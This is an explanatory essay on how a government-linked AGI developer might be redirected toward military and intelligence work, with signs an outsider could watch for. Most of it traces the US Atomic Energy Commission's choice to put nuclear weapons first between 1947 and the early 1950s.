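# Pressure to redirect a government-linked AGI developer toward military and intelligence work

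## What would it mean to redirect a government-linked AGI developer?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human ability across all or nearly all cognitive tasks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are openly trying to build systems of roughly this kind (Barnett and Scher 2025, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*), and none of them belongs to a government. Proposals made since 2024 would bring such a developer under government ownership, or at least tie it closely to the US government. A developer is government-linked if a government charters it, owns some or all of it, directs it or supplies most of its money. The government's military and intelligence agencies would then be customers with unusual power over what the developer builds first, and they might redirect it from the civilian purposes it was meant to serve. The main precedent is the US Atomic Energy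 Commission, a civilian body that made weapons its top priority within weeks of opening in 1947.

Definitions of AGI vary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the wording above. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured with test batteries designed for people. The difference could matter a good deal in a statute, because the date on which a duty that begins "at AGI" takes effect would depend on the definition.

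Compute means the specialized chips, software and data centers used to train and run AI models. Safety work is research, testing and monitoring meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm or escaping human control. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes that a government-run project have teams for alignment (getting a system to use its abilities as people intend), internal auditors, and risk monitors who are separate from the staff managing the risks.

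A national-security customer is a military or intelligence agency that buys from the developer, funds it or sets requirements for it. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) lists what such customers are likely to want: autonomy, faster decisions, cyber operations, targeting, and command and control.

Redirection is a lasting shift of money, compute, staff or research aims from the developer's civilian mission to national-security work. The civilian mission consists of the public purposes other than defense that a charter names, such as science, welfare and safe development. The term is neutral, since a legislature might order such a shift lawfully and might be right to do so. A developer founded to win a military advantage may be dangerous, but it has not been redirected in this sense because it never had a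 civilian mission.

### How tightly a government can hold a developer

The loosest tie between a government and a developer is an ordinary contract, in which an agency pays for a service and either side can leave when the term ends. In October 2026 the US health department planned to keep providing Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to its staff under a new contract after a $1 deal expired (Bruce, 2026, *HHS plans no-bid enterprise AI deal with Anthropic*). The Pentagon had awarded Anthropic a $200 million contract in July 2025 (George Washington University, 2026, *Media Tip Sheet*), but by early October 2026 it had stopped using the company's products after a dispute over terms (정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*).

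Long-term funding makes a developer more dependent on the government, because the developer hires people and leases data centers expecting next year's money. The closest current example involves software rather than an AGI developer. In March 2026 the Pentagon moved to make Palantir's intelligence and targeting platform, the Maven Smart System, a "program of record", meaning an approved program with its own place in the defense budget. That signals a longer commitment, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

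Part ownership can give a government votes or board seats. According to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026), this was still only an idea for US AI developers in July 2026, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was floating a 5 percent stake in each leading company for US sovereign funds.

A chartered developer is one whose purpose, powers and duties are fixed by a law, called a statutory charter. A charter gives the state more say than a minority stake usually does, but it also lets outsiders hold the developer to a public text, and it can bind the agencies as well.

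A developer is most closely tied to a government in a national project, a single government-directed effort to build AGI, whoever formally owns it. Barnett and Scher describe a US version in which Washington either centralizes all the country's leading AI development or backs one company, then races to build systems far smarter than human experts. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a less warlike design, a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies that would concentrate the largest training runs at one site, under several decision-makers.

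A 5 percent stake without votes probably gives a government less influence over a developer than a contract that supplies half its revenue. A commenter on *Soft Nationalization*, an online essay about how Washington might come to control AI labs, wrote that owning frontier AI is not the same as controlling it. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* sorts state control by how much authority the government has, from visibility (the government can see what a lab is doing) through conditional permission and "operational integration" to nationalization (the transfer of a company, or of control over it, to the state). Operational integration includes classified development, dependence on defense and intelligence purchases, and government direction of computing capacity. All of that can happen while a company stays in private hands, so redirection could begin well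 before anyone passes a charter.

The United States does not yet have a chartered AGI developer. In mid-2026 the Cairo Review judged the country "not close to formal nationalization", though it saw the leading labs coming to operate like regulated strategic infrastructure. Claims about how a chartered developer would behave therefore rest on analogies with older agencies, on proposals, and on disputes between the government and private companies. These are imperfect guides because the older agencies built different things, nobody has tried the proposals, and a private company can refuse a customer in ways that a chartered one perhaps could not.

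### When military work becomes redirection

Competition between civilian and military work would probably show first in compute, because every use draws on the same chips. Anthropic has described its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and stated that demand has historically exceeded capacity, according to Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. If that is typical, shortage is the normal condition of a leading lab, and the question of who goes first comes up all the time. Gan writes the lab's choice as

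$$x + s + i = 1$$

where $x$ is the share of compute that goes to capability research (making stronger models), $s$ the share for safety research and $i$ the share that serves customers. Gan's illustrative starting point is 50, 5 and 45 percent. Actual labs differ: one lab's 2026 accounts put at least 73 percent of its compute spending outside paying customers.

Gan's model has no military claimant, but it is easy to add one. Suppose a national-security customer wants 10 percent of all the compute.

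If the military is *one customer among several*, it buys that 10 percent out of $i$, on the same terms as a bank or a hospital chain. When chips run short, it waits its turn or pays more. This is not redirection, because the developer can do a great deal of military work on these terms and still follow its own mission.

Under *military priority*, the military's needs come first when resources are short. Its share $m$ comes off the top, and everyone else divides the remainder:

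$$x + s + i = 1 - m$$

If the other customers bear the whole 10-point loss, their share falls from 45 percent to 35, and they lose more than a fifth of their compute. If capability research bears it, that share falls from 50 percent to 40, and progress slows by about 11 percent on Gan's example assumption that the pace of research follows the square root of its compute. Safety research has only 5 points, so it could not absorb the loss, and a military claim half as large would be enough to end it. These numbers are invented, but a small budget is easier to eliminate than a large one, and safety's is by far the smallest in Gan's scenario.

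Under *military purpose*, the developer exists mainly to meet military needs. Military requirements are official statements of what the armed forces need and what a supplier must then deliver. These can set the aims of capability research while its share stays at 50 percent, so the equation may not change, and an outsider who watched only the shares would miss the shift.

A developer has been redirected if military work becomes its purpose or takes priority over its other work, and the change lasts. Lending its chips to the defense of the power grid for a month would not count. The minimum duration is a matter of judgment, but one budget cycle seems sensible, since military work that continues into the next year's budget is part of the developer's plans.

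None of this follows directly from how closely a developer is tied to the government. Barnett and Scher expect that softer forms of government involvement could differ in whether they aim primarily at military dominance. A national project could in principle keep a civilian purpose, and a company with only government contracts could lose its civilian purpose.

### Why the model itself gives little away

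Nuclear inspectors can measure uranium enrichment. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), comparing AI with earlier arms control, notes that civilian power reactors use low-enriched uranium, while weapons need highly enriched uranium or plutonium. AI has no equivalent measure, because the same models, training methods and chips serve both civilian and military users. Military claims about AI are also hard to check from outside. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) points out that software, unlike a nuclear weapon, mostly cannot be visibly demonstrated.

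Claude is the clearest case so far of a model used for both civilian and military work. Banner Health, a US nonprofit with 33 acute-care hospitals, built its staff assistant on Claude. Its cancer doctors use the assistant to condense referral files that can run to 300 pages, according to Anthropic's *Banner Health battles physician burnout with Claude-powered AI platform*. Claude models also supplied the language functions of the Maven Smart System. A former Maven official said in an interview cited by CSIS that language models can help military analysts using the system interpret an adversary's intent and find patterns across thousands of objects flagged by image-recognition software. Both uses rely on much the same skill, digesting more material than people have time to read. Olson (2026) wrote in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* that the model that helps people with marketing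 emails and dinner recipes also had a part in the 2026 strikes on Iran.

It is less clear how large a part Claude played. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes Claude as an add-on that linked Maven's other modules and did not itself recommend targets. An unnamed official cited by CSIS credited language models with a fivefold gain in targeting speed, on top of the tenfold gain from image recognition. The two accounts are compatible, since a component can make the whole system faster without recommending targets.

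The line between military and civilian AI is hardest to draw in the main training run, which produces one general model for everybody, and easier to draw afterwards, when people adapt that model, install it somewhere and agree on terms of use. *The Tragedy of Productivity* therefore goes too far in concluding that restricting military AI while permitting civilian AI is "structurally impossible". By September 2026 the Pentagon was deploying "military-tuned" versions of leading models, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, and tuning is a separate step that takes its own data and staff. Moving a model onto classified networks is another separate step, and a laborious one according to the Pentagon's technology chief.

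Civilian work can also be put to military use after it leaves the developer's control. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on technology for disaster response, gives the example of a flood-mapping system that later supports border surveillance. In such a case, the developer may not have shifted any money or staff. Military use of a model is therefore weak evidence of redirection, and how the developer runs itself is better evidence.

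### What an outsider could look for

| Sign | What would point to redirection | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | National-security money becomes the part the developer cannot afford to lose | Military contracts add money while civilian spending also grows |
| Compute | In a shortage, military jobs run and civilian jobs wait | A brief emergency |
| Senior staff | Leading researchers move to military projects and stay there | Ordinary turnover |
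| Research agenda | Military requirements decide what the next model must do | Civilian and military users want the same ability |
| Classified share | Secrecy spreads from particular uses to the training of the main models | Protection against theft of the models |
| Delays | Civilian projects slip repeatedly while military ones keep their dates | The civilian projects were harder |
| Safety work | It loses chips, people, testing time or access to classified models | A reorganization moves the same work to other teams |

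No single row in the table is enough to establish whether a developer has been redirected, and every row requires a baseline. If a new developer puts the military first from its opening weeks, there is no earlier civilian budget to compare against, so outsiders have to measure it against its charter.

The research agenda probably deserves the most weight, because it is the sign most likely to reveal a change of purpose when ownership stays the same. But it is hard to interpret. Basic research on computer vision or language serves both civilian and military users, so a project's topic reveals little about its purpose. Knowing who can start or cancel projects is more informative.

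Compute is easier to observe. Cloud providers can tell whether a job is training a model or running one, according to research that Gan cites, but they cannot tell as easily what the training is for. Disclosure would help with this. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) recommends that institutions declare their military funding and affiliations and commit to keeping civilian and military staff, models, infrastructure and money separate. A developer could reasonably publish its funding and separate its staff. Separating its models would be much harder, because it would lose some of the savings from training one general model for all users.

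Classification is a sign of redirection that also hides the other signs. Once the main training runs are secret, outsiders can no longer see the agenda, the delays or much of the staffing. According to the same work, rapid militarization encourages premature deployment, especially in closed or classified settings. Outsiders would also be slowest to notice in those settings that safety testing had shrunk.

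For safety work, a public commitment at least gives outsiders a number to check. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligent systems. But such a share is informative only if the developer classifies its work accurately. Gan notes that safety research is hard to tell from capability research, and that legitimate safety research can advance capability. A chartered developer could keep its reported safety share steady by counting reliability tests for a targeting tool, so an outsider would need to know what the safety staff are working on as well as how many chips they have.

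## Why did the civilian Atomic Energy Commission put weapons first in 1947?

The US Atomic Energy Commission took over the country's nuclear program from the Army on January 1, 1947. On February 2 its scientific advisers, all civilians, agreed almost unanimously that weapons should come first. The Commission's charter is the baseline for judging that choice.

Most of the detail about these months comes from the official history, Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield* (1972). The Commission published the book, gave the two historians complete access to its files and, by their account, never made them change an interpretation. Secrecy rules kept the numbers of weapons out of print.

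### How Congress ranked defense and welfare

The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* directed that atomic energy should serve public welfare, living standards, free competition and world peace "so far as practicable", but subject at all times to "the paramount objective of assuring the common defense and security". Congress also gave a reason for caution about civilian use, noting that nobody could yet determine how it would affect society, while the bomb's military significance was "evident".

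The working sections of the Act are less one-sided than its opening. Congress *directed* the Commission to support research and to produce fissionable material, chiefly uranium-235 and plutonium, which can be used in either a bomb or a reactor. But it only *authorized* the Commission to make bombs, and only as far as the president expressly consented, at least once a year. The president also had to decide each year how much fissionable material to produce, so a president could lawfully have kept the number of bombs very small.

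Commercial uses of atomic energy took longer to approve. Before licensing any industrial use, the Commission had to send the president a report on the likely social, political, economic and international effects of that use. The president would send the report to Congress, and the Commission then had to wait until Congress had been in session for 90 days.

The president appointed the five full-time commissioners who headed the agency, and the Senate had to confirm them. Under them, a general manager ran four divisions: research, production, engineering and military application. Congress required the head of military application to be a member of the armed forces, and it created no division for electric power or medicine.

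Three committees watched or advised the commissioners:

- The **Military Liaison Committee** consisted of representatives of the War and Navy Departments. The Commission had to consult it on every matter that *the committee* considered related to military applications, including the allocation of fissionable material for military research. It had no vote and no veto. If it objected to something the Commission did or failed to do, it could appeal to the secretaries of war and the navy, and either of them could take the dispute to the president for a final decision. The Act's sections on organization gave hospitals, universities and power companies no such route.
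- The **General Advisory Committee** consisted of nine civilians who advised on scientific and technical matters. The president appointed them without a Senate vote.
- The **Joint Committee on Atomic Energy** was the oversight committee of Congress, and the Commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed".

### What the Army handed over

The Manhattan Project, the Army's wartime program to build the bomb, left the Commission with plants, laboratories and offices in 13 states. Hewlett and Duncan count more than 2,000 military personnel, 4,000 civilian government employees and 38,000 contractor employees. The Commission's first *Report to the Congress by the United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1947) gives higher figures for December 1946, with more than 5,000 direct employees and more than 50,000 working for contractors. Companies such as General Electric and Monsanto ran the main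 plants, as they had under the Army.

The Commission also got its money from the Army. It received $501 million from War Department accounts, of which $264 million was already committed to existing contracts and other obligations. The commissioners had so little time to prepare the following year's budget that they relied largely on the Army's experience and estimates. The civilian agency therefore started with factories the Army had built to make bombs and a budget the Army had largely worked out.

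The bomb factories were in poor shape. Plutonium came from three reactors at Hanford, in Washington State. Running them had made their graphite blocks swell, which bent the aluminum tubes that held the uranium fuel and carried the cooling water. The Army had shut down the oldest reactor early in 1946 to preserve it, and the other two ran at reduced power. Unless engineers could stop the swelling, all three might become useless within a few years. The chemical plants that extracted plutonium from the spent fuel also dumped the uranium into underground tanks with the radioactive waste.

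Uranium was already scarce. The Commission expected about 3,125 tons of uranium oxide in the year ending April 1, 1948, most of it from a single mine in the Belgian Congo. Nearly all of the oxide would go straight into production. Miners would exhaust most of the ore in the mine's upper levels during 1947, and the mine might then have to close for a year while they sank a new shaft.

Before the commission took over, only General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, and a few of his staff knew how many bombs the country had. Robert Bacher, the only physicist among the five commissioners, went to the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in New Mexico around the New Year to inspect the stockpile.

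The commissioners' jobs were also insecure. The Senate did not confirm them until April 9, after ten weeks of hearings and debate. On the first day of hearings, January 27, the chairman, David Lilienthal, told senators that, for the time being, the Commission's first duty was to turn atomic energy into a weapon. Lilienthal, who had previously run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency, added that what mattered most to him was that atomic energy could serve either peace or destruction. The commissioners had now told Congress publicly that weapons came first, but they had not settled what this meant for reactors, laboratories and scarce uranium. They turned to the General Advisory Committee to work that out.

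### The advisers' choice on February 2

Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos during the war, chaired the committee. Its members included the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, and Harvard's president, James Conant. According to Hewlett and Duncan, every member had taken part in the wartime program, while most of the commissioners had not.

The meeting began with two secret figures Oppenheimer had asked for, the size of the stockpile and the rate of production. Lilienthal agreed to give them only aloud, to within 20 percent, and with officers of the Military Liaison Committee in the room. The members closed their notebooks and Bacher recited the figures.

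They also had a report on reactors by Walter Zinn, who directed the Argonne laboratory near Chicago. Zinn argued for power reactors but saw that fuel was the obstacle. He hoped to solve this with breeder reactors, which would make more fissionable material than they used. Each nucleus that splits releases slightly more than two neutrons on average. One neutron keeps the chain reaction going, and another can turn an atom of ordinary uranium into plutonium if very few neutrons are wasted.

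In the short run, though, reactors would compete with bombs for material. Zinn estimated that the six reactors then under development would cost $30 million and need an inventory of 280 kilograms of uranium-235. Each year they would use up about 34 kilograms and produce at most 14 kilograms of new fissionable material, a net loss of at least 20 kilograms. Reactors and bombs drew on the same supply of uranium-235 and plutonium, much as projects in an AI laboratory share compute, except that reactors and bombs use the material up.

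Oppenheimer told the committee that there had been almost no progress since the autumn of 1945. Nobody had really explored new weapons, and nobody had built a new reactor or organized a program to develop one. Only the production of radioactive isotopes for research had met expectations. Because nearly everything had lagged, the committee had to choose what to put first and couldn't simply recommend more effort in one area.

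Thinking aloud after lunch, Oppenheimer said he understood the value of weapons but could not accept putting reactors second. He thought a working power reactor could lead the public to see atomic energy as a promise of peace rather than a threat of war, and that with top priority, some power might be available in a year or two.

Fermi shared the hope, but he thought weapons had to come first because the international situation was dangerous. He wanted more plutonium, a test of existing weapons, and work on a thermonuclear (hydrogen) bomb, which nobody yet knew how to build. He also objected that a demonstration of nuclear power would have a good psychological effect but would mean little unless the Commission greatly increased its supply of fissionable material.

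Most of the others agreed with Fermi, and the discussion soon turned to Los Alamos's problems. Most of the laboratory's well-known scientists had left, and its temporary buildings were falling apart. Oppenheimer was still reluctant, but he accepted that the country would need to keep making and improving bombs, and argued for a strong weapons laboratory. He suggested that a reactor program there might do more to attract exceptional scientists than hydrogen-bomb work would. Rabi feared that this would spread the effort too thin.

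By the end, the committee agreed almost unanimously that the Commission should first rebuild Los Alamos and speed up weapons research, especially on thermonuclear designs. Even within reactor work, Fermi and Oppenheimer now put the plutonium reactors at Hanford ahead of any reactor for power or research. Hewlett and Duncan write that most members chose weapons out of duty and without enthusiasm.

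Oppenheimer's later account agrees. In March 1954, when the government was questioning his loyalty, he wrote to Kenneth Nichols, who had been Groves's deputy in the Manhattan Project. In the letter, published as *Oppenheimer Replies* (1954), he recalled that the committee had set out in 1947 to form its own view of the priorities. It considered atomic power and basic science important but gave top priority to weapons. He had an obvious motive to stress his work on the bomb, and he left out his hesitation. But the official history, written later from the Commission's files, also reports that the committee put weapons first.

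### From advice to the president's approval

When the committee met again from March 28 to 30, Carroll Wilson, the Commission's general manager, told the advisers that weapon production faced a real emergency. He reported that the Commission had approved double shifts to build a plant in Ohio for a critical bomb part. He had decided to keep the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos and was discussing weapons tests with the Military Liaison Committee.

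General Electric ran the Hanford plant and was also setting up a laboratory in Schenectady, New York, to develop atomic power. Wilson wanted the company to do much more at Hanford and much less on power reactors. His advisory committee agreed about Hanford but was less willing to order cuts at Schenectady. It preferred to explain the full plan for Hanford to the company and let the company see why production had to come first.

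At the end of the three days Oppenheimer summed up what the committee had in effect recommended:

| Work | What it was for | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | Developing and improving weapons | First above all |
| Redox, a new chemical process | Recovering uranium as well as plutonium from spent fuel | Second only to weapons |
| New reactors at Hanford | Making plutonium | Slightly below Redox |
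| Repairs to the old Hanford reactors; recovery of uranium from the waste tanks | Keeping up the supply of plutonium and uranium | Much lower |
| Fast-breeder and high-flux reactors | Breeding new fuel; testing materials and research | First among reactors under development |
| General Electric's power-breeder reactor | Power and new fuel | Below the company's work on Redox and Hanford |
| The Daniels reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee | An early demonstration of electric power | Suspend until more basic studies are complete |

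The work at the top of the list also had possible civilian value. Seaborg pointed out that breeder reactors might depend on a process like Redox, and any power program would need the uranium that Hanford was discarding. The project closest to Oppenheimer's February hope, a quick public demonstration of peaceful power, ended up at the bottom, but it was in technical trouble anyway. John Manley, the committee's secretary, had visited Oak Ridge that winter and found obstacles that made a practical power reactor less likely, or at least would delay it so long that there was little point in starting early. The project's suspension is therefore weaker evidence of military priority than it looks.

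The clearest evidence is a memorandum to President Harry Truman about production in 1947. The commissioners approved a draft on March 27, and by April 2 Lilienthal, the secretaries of war and the navy and Admiral William Leahy had signed it. It began with the finding of the service secretaries and the Joint Chiefs of Staff that the supply of atomic weapons was "not adequate to meet the security requirements of the United States". It then proposed a maximum number of kilograms for all uses other than weapons, and limited those uses to essential research that might improve the production of materials and weapons. This was an unusually strong form of military priority, because it capped the civilian share and left the rest for weapons.

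On April 3 the commissioners took a separate, more general report to the White House. It described the supply of bombs as very small but left the number blank, and Lilienthal told Truman the figure aloud. None of the bombs was assembled. The civilian teams that had assembled them in the past had broken up, and the military had not finished training replacements. The report also covered the Hanford reactors, the wasteful separation process, the shortage of ore and of certain bomb parts, and the need for tests. Hewlett and Duncan write that Truman was visibly shocked.

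Before Lilienthal could explain what the Commission proposed to do, an aide brought news that the Senate had voted 52 to 38 against sending the nominations back to committee, which made confirmation almost certain. Truman approved the production memorandum on April 16 and asked Lilienthal to keep the signed copy, with the numbers added in ink, because it was too sensitive for the White House files.

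### Did the military force the choice?

The February decision came too early to fit the simplest explanation, that the armed forces pressured a weak new agency, though they had the means to do so. The advisers ranked weapons first two months before the service secretaries signed the finding that the stockpile was inadequate. On January 31 the Commission still had no director of military application. It had turned down the services' first candidate, Nichols, because it wanted a clean break with the wartime administration, and it spent two months negotiating with the Army for the officer it wanted.

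The Commission had not been working closely with the Military Liaison Committee either. In early March Lilienthal wrote to the committee's chairman to apologize for the delay in calling their two bodies' first meeting. He presumably meant the first formal meeting since the takeover, because the Commission had told Congress in January that the two had met. Some of the committee's officers attended the advisers' session on February 2, and their presence may have discouraged open dissent. But Hewlett and Duncan do not report that any of these officers spoke in the debate, and Oppenheimer felt free to argue for reactors.

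Pressure from the Senate was heavier. Arthur Vandenberg, the senior Republican whose amendment had created the Military Liaison Committee, warned Lilienthal in January that there must not be "a single closed door" to that committee or to Congress. By spring, Robert Taft, another leading Republican, was willing to consider returning atomic energy to the Army. The commissioners needed votes from these senators or enough of their colleagues, and looking firm on defense could only help. This may partly explain why Lilienthal spoke as he did at the hearing and why the Commission accepted its advisers' ranking so readily. It does not explain the ranking itself, because the advisers already had their posts and did not need Senate votes.

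### Did the charter force it?

The commissioners gave the charter as their reason. In its *Second Semiannual Report to the Congress* (July 1947), the Commission cited the "paramount objective" clause and reported that it was "accordingly" giving major attention to weapons. The president, with the advice of the armed forces, had fixed the size of the program. The charter was more than an excuse found afterwards, since the Commission had cited the same clause in its January report, before the advisers had ranked anything.

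However, the clause is too loose to have dictated the ranking, because "common defense and security" can cover a good deal besides bombs. In the July report the commissioners argued that neglecting basic research would lose the country its lead in atomic energy and atomic weapons, so the clause could justify a physics laboratory almost as well as a bomb plant. On February 2 Oppenheimer treated the order of weapons and reactors as an open question. In Hewlett and Duncan's account, Fermi answered him by pointing to the international situation and the shortage of material, and nobody cited the statute in reply.

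The charter probably mattered most after the decision. Because Congress had not put public welfare first, the Commission did not have to explain to the Joint Committee why its largest efforts went into bombs, but it would have had to explain putting them elsewhere.

### Did the scientists choose freely?

The record of February best fits the explanation that the advisers put weapons first on their own judgment. They heard how many bombs there were, considered the alternative and chose weapons, and their chairman changed his mind during the meeting. By March the commissioners were busy with the confirmation fight, and the committee's opinions were, in Hewlett and Duncan's words, "almost overriding".

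But this was the judgment of a particular group of civilians, who had helped to make the first bombs and knew better than anyone how far Los Alamos had declined. A committee of doctors and power engineers might have taken the threat as seriously and still ranked the work differently. The advisers chose the priority themselves, but they took much of their view of the danger from the government they were advising. Oppenheimer wrote in 1954 that the government called on scientists for technical judgment "against a background of the official views of the government" on military and political matters, and that setting military requirements was not his committee's function.

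The state of the plants was another reason to put weapons first. Nearly everything about to fail in early 1947 belonged to the bomb program, because the Army had built little else. Fermi's practical point would have carried some weight in a peaceful world too, since power reactors also needed more fissionable material. The threat from abroad better explains why the committee wanted new weapons and tests as well as repairs.

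Military pressure is therefore the weakest explanation for the February decision, though it explains more about the April memorandum, where the services' finding came first. The scientists' judgment explains why the Commission put weapons first, and the charter made that ranking easy to adopt and defend.

### Was this redirection?

When the Atomic Energy Commission opened, its money and staff were already going mainly to weapons, so it was mostly not redirected toward them. Its charter named civilian purposes but ranked them below defense. The civilians who took over in January 1947 kept the Army's main priority and gave a new justification for it.

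Some research did shift toward weapons. Oppenheimer recalled that Los Alamos had several purposes just after the war, including science only indirectly related to weapons, and that his committee asked the Commission to make weapons the laboratory's central program. The Army had started the broad electric power program that included the Daniels reactor, but the civilian advisers recommended suspending that reactor. These changes in research aims were small compared with what the Commission inherited.

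The civilian mission also continued. By July 1947 the Commission was sending more than 100 shipments of radioisotopes a month to hospitals and other research institutions. It called large-scale electric power a major goal, "if long term".

Weapons were the Commission's top priority from its first winter. Hewlett and Duncan describe its first six years as a shift from hope for peaceful uses of atomic energy to a grim acceptance of weapons, with a sharp break in the summer of 1949, shortly before the decision to pursue the hydrogen bomb. Their account fairly describes what people like Lilienthal and Oppenheimer hoped for, but it fits the Commission's order of priorities less well.

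The first clause of an AGI developer's charter would matter in the same way. If its statute copied the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the developer could put military work first from the day it opened without breaking its charter. Critics could not cite the statute against it and could object only that Congress had ranked the purposes wrongly. When the U.S. Congress rewrote the atomic energy law in 1954, it kept defense as the "paramount objective".

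## How did military demand keep its hold on the Commission, and what loosened it?

The emergency that had helped put weapons first in 1947 had largely passed by mid-1948. Los Alamos had tested three improved bombs in the Pacific, and the Commission had 50 nuclear cores, the fissionable parts of its bombs, up from 13 a year earlier. The Commission could then have turned toward reactors and research, but weapons work grew much faster than its other programs. By fiscal year 1952, research in physics, chemistry, biology and medicine made up only about 3 percent of its spending.

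### How requirements became production targets

The president had to approve production each year, but in practice the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers, stated how many weapons they needed, the Commission worked out what its plants could make, and the president signed the resulting figures. Truman set this pattern in April 1947 when he approved a memorandum, making the chiefs' requirement the Commission's target.

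The Commission bought the uranium, made the plutonium and built the weapons out of its own appropriation, so a service that wanted more bombs did not have to give up ships or aircraft. The chiefs therefore had little reason to ask for fewer. Hospitals, universities and power companies, unlike the services, could not submit requirements for the president to sign.

Better bomb designs did not free much material for civilian use either. The 1948 tests showed the Commission how to make more bombs from the same plutonium and uranium, but in 1949 the Joint Chiefs asked for a larger stockpile than the existing plants could supply. Truman sent the request to a special National Security Council committee that included Lilienthal and the secretaries of state and defense, then approved it that October.

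The Commission did better, for a while, in its dispute with the services over who should keep the finished bombs. The services argued that they could not plan to fight with weapons that another agency held. The Commission wanted the bombs to stay in civilian hands until the president ordered their use, and in July 1948, during the Berlin blockade, Truman sided with the Commission. The Korean War weakened this arrangement. In 1950 the Commission agreed to send bombs without their cores to bases in Britain, and in the spring of 1951 Truman gave the Air Force nine cores. In 1952 the government adopted a new formula for dividing the stockpile.

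Custody of the cores had little effect on the Commission's priorities. Until 1951 it held every core, but it still planned production around what the military chiefs required.

### The hydrogen bomb debate

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949, ending the American monopoly. On October 5 Lewis Strauss, one of the five commissioners, sent Lilienthal a memo recommending an all-out effort on the hydrogen bomb, according to Time's *A Matter of Energy*. The Super, as scientists called it, would fuse light atoms instead of splitting heavy ones as an ordinary atomic bomb does, and its designers could in theory make it as large as they liked by adding more heavy hydrogen.

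The Commission turned again to Oppenheimer's committee. In its report of October 30, the General Advisory Committee (1949) said its task was to consider whether the Commission was making "all appropriate progress in assuring the common defense and security". The wording came from the charter's paramount objective, and nobody had asked the advisers whether weapons were taking too much from the civilian program.

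At this stage the pressure came mainly from Strauss, a few physicists and Congress, rather than the generals. Edward Teller of Los Alamos was promoting the Super, and Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez at Berkeley wanted to build a reactor to supply it with tritium, a rare form of hydrogen. General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the advisers that the Super's main advantage would be psychological. A few days later Strauss himself said that the Commission did not know whether the military wanted it.

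Hewlett and Duncan describe the committee's report in detail. It has a reputation as a stand against the arms race, but it began by asking for more weapons work. The advisers were dissatisfied with the output of fissionable material. They gave high priority to studying new plants, to atomic weapons for use on the battlefield, and to a reactor that could make tritium, plutonium and other materials. They then advised against an all-out effort on the Super, for several reasons:

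- **Feasibility.** The basic theory was incomplete, and the bomb would probably need large amounts of tritium. The committee still gave a concerted effort a better than even chance of success within five years.
- **Use.** A bomb small enough for an aircraft might be 100 times as powerful as existing ones, and a ship could carry something bigger still. Nobody could confine such a weapon to military targets, so building it would extend "the policy of exterminating civilian populations".
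- **Need.** If the Soviet Union built a Super and used it, the United States could retaliate adequately with the atomic bombs it already had.

The members present agreed on that advice but not on how final it should be. Six, including Oppenheimer and Conant, called the Super "a weapon of genocide" and wanted the country to renounce it unconditionally. Fermi and Rabi called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" but proposed asking other nations to join in a pledge. They did not specify what to do if those nations refused, and Hewlett and Duncan presume that the two would then have reluctantly supported building the weapon. Seaborg, who was in Sweden, had written to Oppenheimer two weeks earlier that he would need to hear good arguments before he could recommend against the program.

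The commissioners met on November 3 and could not agree. Lilienthal wanted to renounce the Super outright. Henry Smyth, a physicist, doubted that it would have much military value for the United States and thought giving it up might help reopen talks on international control. Gordon Dean, a lawyer, thought a public renunciation would damage morale at home and in Western Europe without impressing Moscow. He proposed a secret diplomatic approach first. Strauss thought it inconsistent to want more powerful atomic bombs but reject the Super.

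Strauss had a point, since the committee had asked for more bombs of other kinds. Its members could answer that a weapon with no upper limit on its size was fundamentally different, but this moral argument carried little weight with anyone who expected a war. In 1949, by Lilienthal's account, Senator Brien McMahon regarded war with Russia as inevitable and the Super as the only sure defense. McMahon chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and had sponsored the bill that put atomic energy under civilian control in 1946. He told Teller that the advisers' report made him sick.

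In the end, three of the five commissioners advised Truman against building the Super, and two supported it. The Joint Chiefs, who had never asked for the weapon, now argued that the United States could not let the Soviet Union be the only country to have it. On January 31, 1950, Truman told the Commission to keep developing every kind of atomic weapon, including the hydrogen bomb.

*The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, an article written after the government declassified the committee's report, concluded that the committee had been basically correct to oppose the bomb. Whether it was correct is hard to settle. The Soviet Union tested a bomb with thermonuclear fuel in August 1953, so it might well not have matched American restraint. But the committee had allowed for this when it argued that the existing stockpile was enough to retaliate with.

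By late 1949 the Commission was choosing among weapons programs, and neither side in this debate proposed giving civilian work priority over them. Even Lilienthal, looking for an alternative to the Super, considered pairing a peace plan with a new high-priority effort on atomic bombs for the battlefield.

### Expansion and a second laboratory

North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, and in October the Commission began a three-year, three-billion-dollar expansion. It chose the Savannah River in South Carolina for new reactors and Paducah, Kentucky, for a new uranium enrichment plant, and it added reactors at Hanford. The Super increased the need for reactor capacity, because neutrons used to make tritium from lithium can't also make plutonium from uranium. In 1952 Truman approved a further expansion, including an enrichment plant at Portsmouth, Ohio.

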